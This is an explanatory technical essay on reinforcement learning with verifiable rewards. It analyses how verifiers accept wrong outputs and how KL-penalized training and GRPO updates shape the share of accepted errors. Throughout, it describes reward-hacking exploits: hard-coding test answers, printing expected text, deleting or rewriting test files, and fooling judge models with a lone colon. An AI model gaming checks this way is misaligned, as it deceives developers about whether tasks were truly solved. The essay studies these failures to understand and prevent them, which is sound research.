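# Conditioning on verifier acceptance rather than true task success

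## Passing the check and solving the task

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by checking each output with an automatic verifier and making the outputs that pass more probable. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use it successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed, mostly for mathematics, code and science problems. Developers want the model to solve the task, but RLVR rewards passing the check, so when the verifier accepts a wrong output, training rewards that output too.

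### From probabilities to rewards

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It produces an output one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the prompt x and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole output y is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

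Every possible answer to a prompt therefore has some probability, though for most strings of text it is extremely small. The probability of a set of outputs is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs in it. If a model writes a correct program on 40% of its attempts, the set of correct programs has a total probability of 0.4. A set's prior mass is its total probability under the base model, which here means the model as it stands when reinforcement learning begins. By then, the model has usually been pretrained on a very large body of text and often trained further on example conversations.

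The training loop is simple. The model writes several answers to each question, the verifier checks them, an algorithm shifts the model towards the answers that passed, and the cycle repeats, often with the same questions. The common algorithm for the shifting step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. It takes a group of outputs to one prompt, each with a reward of 1 or 0, and computes an advantage for each:

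advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the model writes eight programs and two pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing programs and lowers it for those in the other six, with a limit on how much a single update can change. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

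The formula does not account for whether a program is right. If one of the two passing programs passed by luck or by cheating, it still gets an advantage of +1.7. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong outputs.

Reward alone also leaves open which of the passing outputs the model should produce. A model that always emits one and the same passing program earns as much as a model that keeps the base model's whole variety of them, as Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out. Developers can settle the matter with a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the trained model π has moved from the base model:

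KL(π ‖ base) = Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / base(y) ]

The sum runs over all outputs. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows when π puts a lot of probability on outputs that the base model would rarely produce. With the penalty, training maximizes the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the penalty's strength. If a model moved all its probability to an output with a base probability of one in a thousand, the divergence would be ln 1000, or about 6.9. At β = 0.01, the penalty would be about 0.07, while the reward for passing is 1. So a weak penalty hardly stops a model from learning to pass, but it favors the ways of passing that change the base model least.

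*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says the penalty is usually meant to prevent reward hacking by keeping the model near its starting point. Many developers of reasoning models now leave it out. Lambert attributes this to longer training runs, in which developers want the model to explore, and to a belief that verifiable rewards are harder to over-optimize than earlier learned reward models.

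### Four outcomes on one task

One of Lambert's examples of a verifiable task is a function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number, starting from fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1. The verifier tests those two values and checks that fib(10) is 55. A program passes if it gets all three right, but it is correct only if it returns the right number for every n. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for this prompt. The counts below are invented, but each cell describes a program that a model could well write.

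| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | A function that returns n when n is below 2, and fib(n−1) + fib(n−2) otherwise (380 programs) | The same function, placed in the second of two code blocks when the test harness runs only the first (20 programs) |
| **Wrong** | A closed formula in floating-point arithmetic, rounded to the nearest integer; rounding errors spoil it once n passes about 70 (30 programs) | A loop that starts the sequence at 1, 1, so that fib(0) returns 1 (570 programs) |

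The true-positive rate is the fraction of correct outputs that pass, here 380 of 400, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the fraction of wrong outputs that pass, here 30 of 600, or 5%. The 30 programs at the lower left are what *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls accepted errors. The error share, q, is the fraction of passing outputs that are wrong, here 30 of 410, or about 7%.

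The false-positive rate and the error share are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested a deliberately weak verifier on 20 candidate programs, 4 of them right and 16 wrong. The verifier ran only the visible tests and accepted printed text as evidence of a correct result. It passed all 20 programs, so its true-positive and false-positive rates were both 100%, and the error share was 80%. The 80% depends on the mix of programs Ray assembled. If the same verifier checked programs from a model that solves nine in ten of these tasks, the error share would be 10%. A false-positive rate measured on someone else's collection of wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to what training will reward, because that also depends on how often the model in question produces each kind of output.

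### What verifiers get wrong

Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by what they compare an output with. Answer checkers extract a final answer and match it against a reference. Their errors are mostly rejections of correct answers. For example, a string matcher may fail "0.5" because the reference reads "1/2". On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers that such checkers passed were right, but the checkers missed between 7% and 14% of the right answers. On general science questions, they missed around half. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, distinguishes wrongly rejecting an answer from crashing. One checker in that audit returned a verdict on only 87.3% of its inputs, but all of those verdicts were correct. Another returned a verdict on every input, and its errors were rejections of correct answers. The model's reward is zero in both cases unless the training code handles crashes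 separately.

Execution-based checkers run the output, such as a program against unit tests. They tend to err by accepting wrong outputs, since a finite set of tests leaves most inputs untried. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, in which an automated attacker found known-wrong patches that passed for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Proof checkers also belong to this group. Lean, the best known, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

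Language models acting as judges tend to err towards accepting. On MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, one such judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, while a rule-based checker produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. But one reward model passed only 2% of wrong responses and rejected 39% of right ones, and tests written by a language model often reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on the family it belongs to.

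Whether an error is random or persistent matters more for training. A random error, such as a timeout on a busy machine, might not recur when the same output is checked again, while a persistent error recurs every time. Gupta and Joshi report a persistent error from Xin's audit, in which a checker accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. If the right answer is 12,345, that checker always accepts 12,346, so training can make this wrong answer more probable, whereas it cannot make a lucky timeout more probable. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately planted persistent errors in verifiers. One verifier rejected right answers in a certain format, another accepted any number within 10% of the right one, and a third accepted any output that contained a chosen keyword.

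### How a wrong output passes

The floating-point formula in the table is an honest mistake of a kind most programmers have made. It is a reasonable attempt at the task, and it passes because the three tests don't cover the inputs where it fails.

A function that returns 55 when n is 10 and n otherwise also passes all three tests, without doing the required computation. This is an exploit, an accepted error that passes by targeting the checker. Ray's catalogue includes programs that hard-code the visible tests, as this one does, and programs that print the expected text when the harness accepts it in place of a computed result. A model working as an agent with access to the surrounding files may be able to rewrite the tests.

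Where the verifier is a model acting as judge, an output can also pass without solving the task because the judge is fooled. The judge may miss a subtle slip in a fluent derivation, or it may accept a response that contains no solution at all. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. Lone symbols and stock openings such as this had an average false-positive rate of 80.6% with Llama-3-70B as the judge, and 6.0% with OpenAI's o1. The flawed derivation is an honest mistake as far as a reader can tell, but a single colon can pass only through a defect in the judge, so it is better classed with the exploits, whatever process inside the model produced it.

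All of these earn the same reward. Moya and colleagues call every one of them a hack, which is sensible for their purpose because the expected reward depends only on the total probability of passing, not on how it divides between right and wrong outputs. Distinguishing the kinds of error is useful for explaining where the outputs come from. Ordinary bugs are common in the code models learn from, but functions written to recognize a test's inputs are presumably much rarer. If so, the two kinds of error have very different prior probabilities when training begins.

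### What counts as success

True success means that an output does what the task was meant to achieve, and somebody has to decide what that was. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the old schoolroom example of reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, which produces the correct answer by an invalid method. In another of its examples, a solution arrives at x = −5 where the true value is 5, but the question asks for |x|, so the final answer is still correct. An answer checker passes both solutions. Both succeed if the task was only to find the number, but they are accepted errors if the task was to reach it by valid reasoning.

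In *PRIME* (Wang, Guo et al., 2026), experts annotated many models' answers to college-level science and mathematics questions and found that 16.98% reached the correct result through a flawed derivation. The paper's benchmark keeps only responses that are hard to verify, and the experts gave each one a label for the final answer and another for the solution as a whole. CompassVerifier-32B, a model built for checking answers, agreed with 88.7% of the final-answer labels but only 73.3% of the whole-solution labels for the same responses.

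Mang and colleagues studied how a small model trained only on final answers reaches correct answers through bad reasoning. They looked especially at what they call miracle steps, where a correct result appears after confused reasoning that does not derive it. When they made the model answer directly, without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution. Memory of the answers from pretraining is probably part of the explanation, though the experiment does not prove it. Recall may be enough for someone who needs only the answer, but for someone who wants a derivation it is an error that the verifier accepts, and possibly one with a high prior probability.

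Even a developer of the first sort has some reason to care whether the derivation is sound. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only if both its final answer and its derivation were correct, it scored 7 to 9 points higher on three sets of competition problems than a model rewarded for final answers alone.

Reward hacking, in the loose sense, means earning reward through errors that the verifier accepts. In the stricter sense, it means that reward rises during training while true success falls. In the Fibonacci example, 41% of the programs pass at the start and 38% both pass and are correct, so about 7% of passing programs are wrong. Suppose training raises the passing rate to 80%. If 30% of passing programs are then wrong, 56% of all programs pass and are correct, and the model has improved despite the hacking. If 60% of passing programs are wrong, only 32% of all programs pass and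 are correct, and the model is worse than at the start even though its reward has almost doubled.

In the ideal case, where the strength of the KL penalty approaches zero, training ends at the base model conditioned on passing the check. We can then predict what fraction of the selected outputs will be wrong without any training, by sampling from the base model, keeping the outputs that pass and counting the errors. Of the 1,000 Fibonacci programs, 410 pass, and 30 of those are wrong.

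## What the penalized optimum contains

A few lines of calculus show why training with a very weak KL penalty should end at the base model conditioned on passing. They also show that the error share, about 7% for the Fibonacci programs, does not depend on the penalty's strength.

### Deriving the optimum

Fix a prompt, and let V(y) be 1 if the verifier passes output y and 0 if it does not. Training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

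Σ π(y) · V(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / base(y) ]

while its probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the constraint on the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

V(y) − β · ( log [ π(y) / base(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

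π(y) = base(y) · exp( V(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The condition has a plain meaning. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the objective. So if two outputs earn the same reward, training must have changed their probabilities by the same factor. Otherwise, shifting some probability between them would lower the penalty at no cost in reward. There is only one such optimum: Dymetman shows that any other distribution falls short of it by exactly β times its KL divergence from it.

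With a pass-or-fail reward, exp(V/β) takes just two values. It is 1 for every output that fails and e^(1/β) for every output that passes, which is about 148 at β = 0.2 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. As β goes to zero, the failing outputs lose all their probability and each passing output ends at

π(y) = base(y) / P(accepted)

where P(accepted) is the base model's own pass rate. This is the conditioned optimum. In a toy example of Dymetman's, a base model has five possible outputs with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three pass. The limit gives those three 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Each has doubled, so the second is still 2.2 times as likely as the first. Of all the distributions that always pass, this one is the closest to the base model, at a KL divergence of −ln P(accepted), here ln 2 or about 0.69.

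When β = 0, unlike when β is very small, nothing in the objective favors keeping the base model's proportions. This derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that developers who leave out the penalty will reach the conditioned optimum. If their models end up near it, that is because of how the training algorithm updates them.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(V/β) as the evidence, and the trained model as the posterior. Under this interpretation, the evidence from a pass-or-fail verifier is that the output passed, which is weaker than evidence that it is correct.

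In the Bayesian view, training can go wrong because the target distribution doesn't express what the developer wants or because the optimizer doesn't reach it. Errors that the verifier accepts are a fault in the target, so even a perfect optimizer would produce them.

### The error share is the same at every β

Let g be the prior mass of right outputs that pass and h the prior mass of accepted errors. The optimum multiplies both by e^(1/β) / Z, and the factor cancels when we take the fraction of passing outputs that are wrong:

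q = h / (g + h)

The pass rate does depend on β:

P(pass after training) = (g + h) · e^(1/β) / [ 1 − g − h + (g + h) · e^(1/β) ]

On a hard prompt, for example, 4% of the base model's answers might be correct and accepted by the verifier, while another 1% are wrong but still accepted.

| β | Outputs that pass | Right and accepted | Accepted errors | Error share q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5% | 4% | 1% | 20% |
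| 1 | 12.5% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 28.0% | 22.4% | 5.6% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88.7% | 70.9% | 17.7% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 79.9% | 20.0% | 20% |

The penalty sets how often the model passes but doesn't change the mix of outputs that pass. A developer who strengthens it to suppress cheating gets fewer accepted errors, but loses accepted right answers in the same proportion. The proportions also stay the same under any finer division of the passing outputs. If honest bugs outnumber hard-coded answers by thirty to one among the base model's passes, the ratio is still thirty to one at the optimum.

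The pass rate depends on the base model's initial pass rate as well as on β. By Dymetman's formulas, reaching a 90% pass rate requires β = 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. A training run uses the same β for every prompt, so a moderate penalty leaves hard prompts further from their limit than easy ones.

### Hard prompts have high error shares

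It helps to split g and h into what the base model contributes and what the verifier contributes. Let p be the base model's accuracy on the prompt, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. Then g = pt and h = (1 − p)f, so

q = (1 − p)f / [ pt + (1 − p)f ]

Suppose the verifier passes every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, which sounds like a good verifier.

| Base accuracy p | Right and accepted | Accepted errors | Error share q |
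|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.0% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.98% | 66% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 95% |

The same arithmetic applies when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease. Even with an accurate test, most positives are false. Conditioning on a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 50 here, so odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 2.

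The table holds f fixed to isolate the effect of p, but f can also vary from prompt to prompt. It may well be higher on hard prompts, if their tests are less thorough or if a model that cannot solve the problem writes more near misses. It could also be lower, for example when the answer is a long number that a wrong derivation will rarely produce.

Real training sets mix prompts of different difficulty, so training can raise the share of all passing outputs that are wrong. Suppose that half the prompts have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, with t = 1 and f = 0.02 for both. Before training, nearly all passing outputs come from the easy prompts, and only about 5.5% of all passing outputs are wrong. At the conditioned optimum, the model passes on every prompt, so half of the passing outputs come from the hard prompts, and 66% of those are wrong. The overall error share is then the average of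 2% for the easy prompts and 66% for the hard ones, or about 34%. With a finite penalty, it is between these two extremes, at about 8% for β = 1 and 31% for β = 0.2.

In this run, the error share among passing outputs climbs from 5.5% towards 34%, although the ratio of wrong to right passing outputs on each prompt stays the same. The increase comes entirely from the hard prompts, which the model used to fail and now passes. True success also rises, from 25.5% of all outputs to about 66%. A rising rate of hacking, averaged over a training set, is therefore not by itself evidence that training has changed which passing outputs the model favors. Testing for that requires comparing error shares prompt by prompt, or weighting the base model's prompts equally.

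### When conditioning raises true success

At the conditioned optimum, the probability of a right answer is 1 − q, or pt / [pt + (1 − p)f], where the denominator is the overall pass rate. This exceeds p exactly when t > f, so conditioning on a pass helps whenever the verifier passes right answers more often than wrong ones on that prompt. The same condition holds at every β, because the optimum multiplies the total probability of right answers by 1 + t(e^(1/β) − 1) and that of wrong answers by 1 + f(e^(1/β) − 1), then divides both by Z.

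How much conditioning helps depends on the ratio t/f, so a verifier that rejects many right answers can still be a good one to condition on. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, the reward model that rejected 39% of right responses still had a ratio of about 30, while the language model judging MATH-500 had a ratio of only 2.5. If those rates held on a prompt with a base accuracy of 10%, conditioning on the reward model's acceptance would raise accuracy to about 77%, while conditioning on the judge's would raise it to only about 22%. Conditioning on Ray's weak verifier changes nothing, because its t and f were both 100%.

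If a verifier never rejects a right answer, t is 1 and f cannot be larger. True success at the optimum is then at least the base accuracy on every prompt, and therefore on average over the training set. Reward hacking in the strict sense, where reward rises while true success falls, cannot happen at this optimum. Reward hacking in the loose sense can still be extensive, as on the prompt where 95% of the passes are wrong, although accuracy there rises from 0.1% to 4.8%. If true success falls on the training prompts with such a verifier, the model is not at the optimum. A fall on other prompts is weaker evidence of this, because the derivation covers only the training prompts.

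With false negatives, true success can fall even at the optimum. This happens on prompts where t < f, and a verifier that is good on average may still have such prompts. Suppose an answer matcher rejects "1/2" when the reference answer is "0.5" but allows a generous numerical tolerance. On a prompt where the base model writes nearly all its right answers as fractions, the matcher might accept 5% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the base accuracy is 50%, conditioning on acceptance lowers it to 33%. A developer who measured only the average rates over the whole dataset would not notice.

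### Errors that recur and errors that do not

So far V(y) has been a fixed property of the output, meaning that the verifier's errors are persistent. A wrong program that always passes earns 1 every time, as a correct program does, so no penalty strength can separate the two.

Random errors behave differently. If the verifier redraws its mistakes at each check, training responds to an output's average reward, which is t for every right output and f for every wrong one. The optimum then multiplies right outputs by exp(t/β) and wrong outputs by exp(f/β), so the ratio of wrong to right is

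[ (1 − p) / p ] · exp( −(t − f) / β )

With random errors, the share of wrong outputs goes to zero as β shrinks, provided that t > f. Take p = 0.01, t = 1 and f = 0.02 again. The share is 42% at β = 0.2 and about 0.5% at β = 0.1. With persistent errors at the same rates, it never falls below 66%, though measuring error rates alone would not distinguish the two verifiers.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the random case for GRPO. Its central quantity is J = t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. In its model, the probability of wrong answers shrinks to zero if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and grows to one if J is negative. Noise that leaves J positive therefore slows learning in this model but does not change where it ends. Adding a KL penalty stops the process partway. For positive J, the probability of error settles at a value below the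 base model's, and that value approaches zero as β does, in agreement with the formula above.

To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems without a KL penalty. They flipped the test suite's verdict at random, independently for each output, at rates they chose. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

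| J | Wrong outputs passed | Right outputs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J did separate improvement from decline. However, the runs lasted only two passes through the data, so they show that progress was slower with noisier verifiers, but not that accuracy would eventually have been the same with all of them. At equal J, accepting wrong answers did somewhat more harm than rejecting right ones.

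The last row shows how much it matters whether errors recur. With t = 0.5 and f = 0.6 on every prompt, conditioning on persistent verdicts could lower accuracy by at most a sixth of its base value, to about 10.7%. Random verdicts at those rates give every wrong answer a slightly higher reward on average than every right one, and training without a penalty drove accuracy almost to zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that answers cut off for length, which receive no reward, added to the decline. When J is positive, random errors are instead less harmful than persistent ones, because training can average them out.

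If a verifier's errors are mostly gaps in its tests, a positive J still guarantees that conditioning beats the base model, but not that the errors disappear. Such a verifier always passes some wrong programs and never passes the others, so the 2% is the share of the base model's wrong programs that it always passes, rather than the chance that it passes any given one. Rad and colleagues point out that their test suite is finite, so even their noise-free runs may have rewarded some persistent errors.

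Many real cases are mixed, and the formula covers them if each output has its own average reward. Suppose a correct program is slow and times out on 5% of checks, while a hard-coded one returns immediately and always passes. At β = 0.01, the optimum multiplies the odds of the hard-coded program relative to the correct one by e^5, or about 148. Flaky tests can therefore favor hard-coded outputs, as well as add noise, if the flakiness mainly affects outputs that actually perform the task.

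### How far a rare behavior can grow

The error share q requires knowing how often bad outputs pass. Often a developer knows only how often the base model produces them. Since P(bad and accepted) cannot exceed P(bad),

P(bad | accepted) ≤ P(bad) / P(accepted)

If the base model deletes the test files in one output in 100,000 and passes 5% of the time, the conditioned optimum deletes them in at most one output in 5,000. If the base model passes only once in 10,000 attempts, the bound rises to 10%. A finite penalty can only make this increase smaller, because e^(1/β) / Z never exceeds 1 / P(accepted).

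The bound goes back to work on quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer alternative to agents that maximize. A quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, and picks at random from a top fraction, such as the top 10%, ranked by its utility function. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's proof that the expected cost of doing this is at most 10 times that of acting from the base distribution, or 100 times for the top 1%. A model conditioned on passing is a quantilizer whose top fraction is the base pass rate.

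*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to agents whose reward signal is wrong in a few states. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward may settle in such a state, and in the worst case it loses nearly all the true reward it could have had. The paper's quantilizing agent instead explores every state and then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If k states are corrupt and n states are above the threshold, the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most k/n. When at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are reasonably common, the agent loses about 6% of the achievable reward.

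How often an agent ends up in a corrupt state depends heavily on whether it samples from actions or from states. In another of their examples, two states are well rewarded, one of them is corrupt, and nearly every action leads to the corrupt one. An agent that picks randomly among actions almost always ends up there, while one that picks randomly between the two states ends up there half the time. A language model's optimum weights outputs by base probability, so an exploit that can be written in a thousand ways gets the combined probability of all thousand.

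The bound is useful for behavior that the base model seldom shows, but not for ordinary bugs. On a prompt with 1% accuracy, P(bad) is 0.99, and dividing by a small pass rate gives a number far above 1. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, states the condition in terms of a teacher who writes a reward function. The teacher may forget some possible failures but should not leave out the mistakes that teachers often make. Incomplete unit tests regularly break this condition because test writers often forget the same edge cases as the programmers whose code the base model learned from.

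### Why heavy-tailed rewards are a different problem

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) seems to contradict all this. It proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls off more slowly than any exponential. A model can then get arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model and doing no better at the real task.

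A model can greatly increase its average reward with little KL divergence by slightly raising the probability of an output with an extremely high reward. Suppose one output in a million receives a mistaken reward of 1,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If still rarer outputs receive still larger rewards, the model can get the same gain with even less divergence.

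This is impossible with a pass-or-fail reward, because no output earns more than 1. Raising one output's probability to 1% adds at most 0.01 to the average reward. To go from a pass rate of 5% to one of 90%, a model has to move most of its probability onto passing outputs. By Dymetman's formula, this requires a KL divergence of at least 2.4 from the base model, and the way to do it with the least divergence is to keep the passing outputs in the same proportions as in the base model. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. They add that bounding has a drawback where extremes matter, since a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

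A binary reward rules out their best case for light-tailed errors as well as the worst case for heavy-tailed ones. They show that weakening the penalty raises true quality indefinitely when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. That argument requires rewards that can keep increasing, so that excellent outputs can score higher than those that were merely lucky. A pass-or-fail verifier gives every answer it accepts the same reward, whether the answer is right or wrong.

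### Close to the base model is not close to people

All the guarantees above compare the trained model with the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this is less reassuring than it seems, because the base model is only a prediction of how people we might trust would act.

The first point is that the direction of the KL divergence matters. Suppose a careful programmer never deletes the tests, and a model trained to imitate this programmer gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand because its data cannot rule it out. The imitation is excellent in one direction, since the divergence from programmer to model is about 0.001. But the divergence from model to programmer is infinite, because the model sometimes deletes the tests and the programmer never does. Suppose the model is then trained on a prompt where deletion always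 passes and a right answer comes up only four times in a thousand. At the conditioned optimum, one output in five deletes the tests, even though no distribution that always passes is closer to the base model.

Cohen and colleagues show in their main theorem that an ideal imitator must assign some probability to such behavior. Their imitator is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about its data and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. For any hypothesis about how the trusted person behaves, there is a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the variant starts with at least about a millionth of the original's weight. No data from before the event can reduce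 that fraction, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until then. Once the event occurs, a reward-seeking agent can adopt the variant's behavior for a KL penalty that depends on those few bits and not on how well the person behaved. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extraordinarily slowly.

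In unfamiliar situations, the prior gives simple behaviors such as "make the tests return true" a minimum probability, even if no one in the training data ever showed them.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student in conversation with a teacher, which was an agent that started from the same model. The agent earned reward when a separate classifier rated the student's replies as positive in sentiment. The researchers capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) per 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher's behavior shifted in the same direction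 but less completely. A second language model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher's better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once the conversation had fallen into a pattern of silence, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise measuring divergence over a whole output rather than per token. Even a total of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event happen every time. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence.

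It is less clear how much of this applies to training with a verifier. The sentiment reward was graded rather than pass-or-fail, and the theorem concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build. The experiment also left one step of the argument untested, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Still, conditioning on a pass can move the model just as far from the base model. The KL divergence is −ln P(accepted), which is about 3 nats for a prompt with a 5% pass rate and 9.2 nats for one that the base model passes once in 10,000 attempts. At the lower pass rate, an exploit with a prior mass of one in 20,000 would account for half of the passing outputs.

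Cohen and colleagues propose having the penalty compare with a pessimistic imitator instead. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it, and the remaining probability goes to asking a human for help. With high probability, staying close to the imitator implies staying at least as close to the trusted person, and the imitator assigns zero probability to anything the person would certainly never do, which conditioning cannot raise. No one yet knows how to compute a usable approximation of the imitator for a language model.

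## How training can depart from the optimum

When the KL penalty is very weak, the optimum of training is close to the conditioned distribution. Training moves toward it in many small steps, each based on a few samples, and most of the network's parameters affect many outputs. As a result, the error share q can differ from the value that conditioning the base model gives.

### Two update rules

Suppose each step multiplies every output's probability by the exponential of its reward and then renormalizes:

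new π(y) = π(y) · exp( η · V(y) ) / Z

The step size is η. All passing outputs get the same factor, e^η, so the ratios between their probabilities never change. After n steps the model is exactly the penalized optimum for β = 1/(nη), and with more steps it approaches the conditioned optimum. Rad and colleagues show that this rule follows if each step maximizes the expected advantage minus a KL penalty measured from the current model rather than from the base model. *LAD* (2026) uses the same idea in a training method that fits the model to the reweighted distribution instead of maximizing expected advantage.

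GRPO is closer to plain gradient ascent. To see the difference, give every output its own adjustable number, a logit θ(y), and let its probability be exp θ(y) divided by the sum of exp θ over all outputs. If P is the current pass rate, the slope of P with respect to θ(y) is

π(y) · [ V(y) − P ]

For a passing output this is π(y) · (1 − P). The factor π(y) is there because the model learns from its own samples, so a common output earns reward more often than a rare one. For two passing outputs a and b, gradient ascent therefore gives

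d/dt log [ π(a) / π(b) ] = (1 − P) · [ π(a) − π(b) ]

The gap between the more probable output and the less probable one widens at an increasing rate. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) derive the same proportionality for GRPO in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the speed on a given prompt but not the direction, and Rad and colleagues find that GRPO's limit on the size of each update has no first-order effect when the steps are small.

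### One exploit against a hundred solutions

If the base model answers a prompt with one exploit with probability 0.02 and with each of 100 different correct solutions with probability 0.001, the pass rate is 12%. Conditioning on acceptance then gives the exploit probability q = 0.02 / 0.12, or about 17%.

Gradient ascent on the logits has an exact solution here. For each output, define w(y) = exp(−θ(y)), so that a smaller w means a larger probability. For a passing output,

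dw/dt = −w · π · (1 − P) = −(1 − P) / Z

because π = 1/(wZ), where Z is the sum of exp θ over all outputs. The right-hand side is the same for every passing output, so all their w values fall at the same speed and the differences between them never change.

Choose the starting logits so that Z = 1. Then w starts at 1/π, which is 50 for the exploit and 1,000 for each right solution, and the gap stays at 950. When the exploit's w has fallen to 1, each right solution's has fallen only to 951. In general, the ratio of the exploit's probability to that of all the right solutions together is

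(950 + w) / (100 · w)

where w is the exploit's value. This is 0.2 at the start and grows without limit as w goes to zero, so q goes to one. The table assumes that the failing outputs are spread over so many strings that their own logits hardly move.

| Pass rate | Exploit | Right solutions | Error share q | Right solutions if ratios stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (start) | 2% | 10% | 17% | 10% |
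| 19% | 9% | 9.6% | 49% | 16% |
| 56% | 50% | 5.3% | 90% | 46% |
| 92% | 91% | 1.0% | 99% | 77% |

This is reward hacking in the strict sense, with a verifier that never rejects a right answer. It cannot happen at the penalized optimum, so the update rule alone causes it here.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove a general version for a model that mixes several fixed policies. Among the policies that earn the highest reward, the one with the most initial weight keeps gaining on the others throughout training. Lochab and colleagues saw the same effect in a small simulation with three passing outputs, where the output that started with the highest probability ended with nearly all of it. When the three started with equal probability, random variation in sampling determined which one came to dominate. So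 if an exploit and a correct solution start with equal probability, q could end near zero in one run and near one in another.

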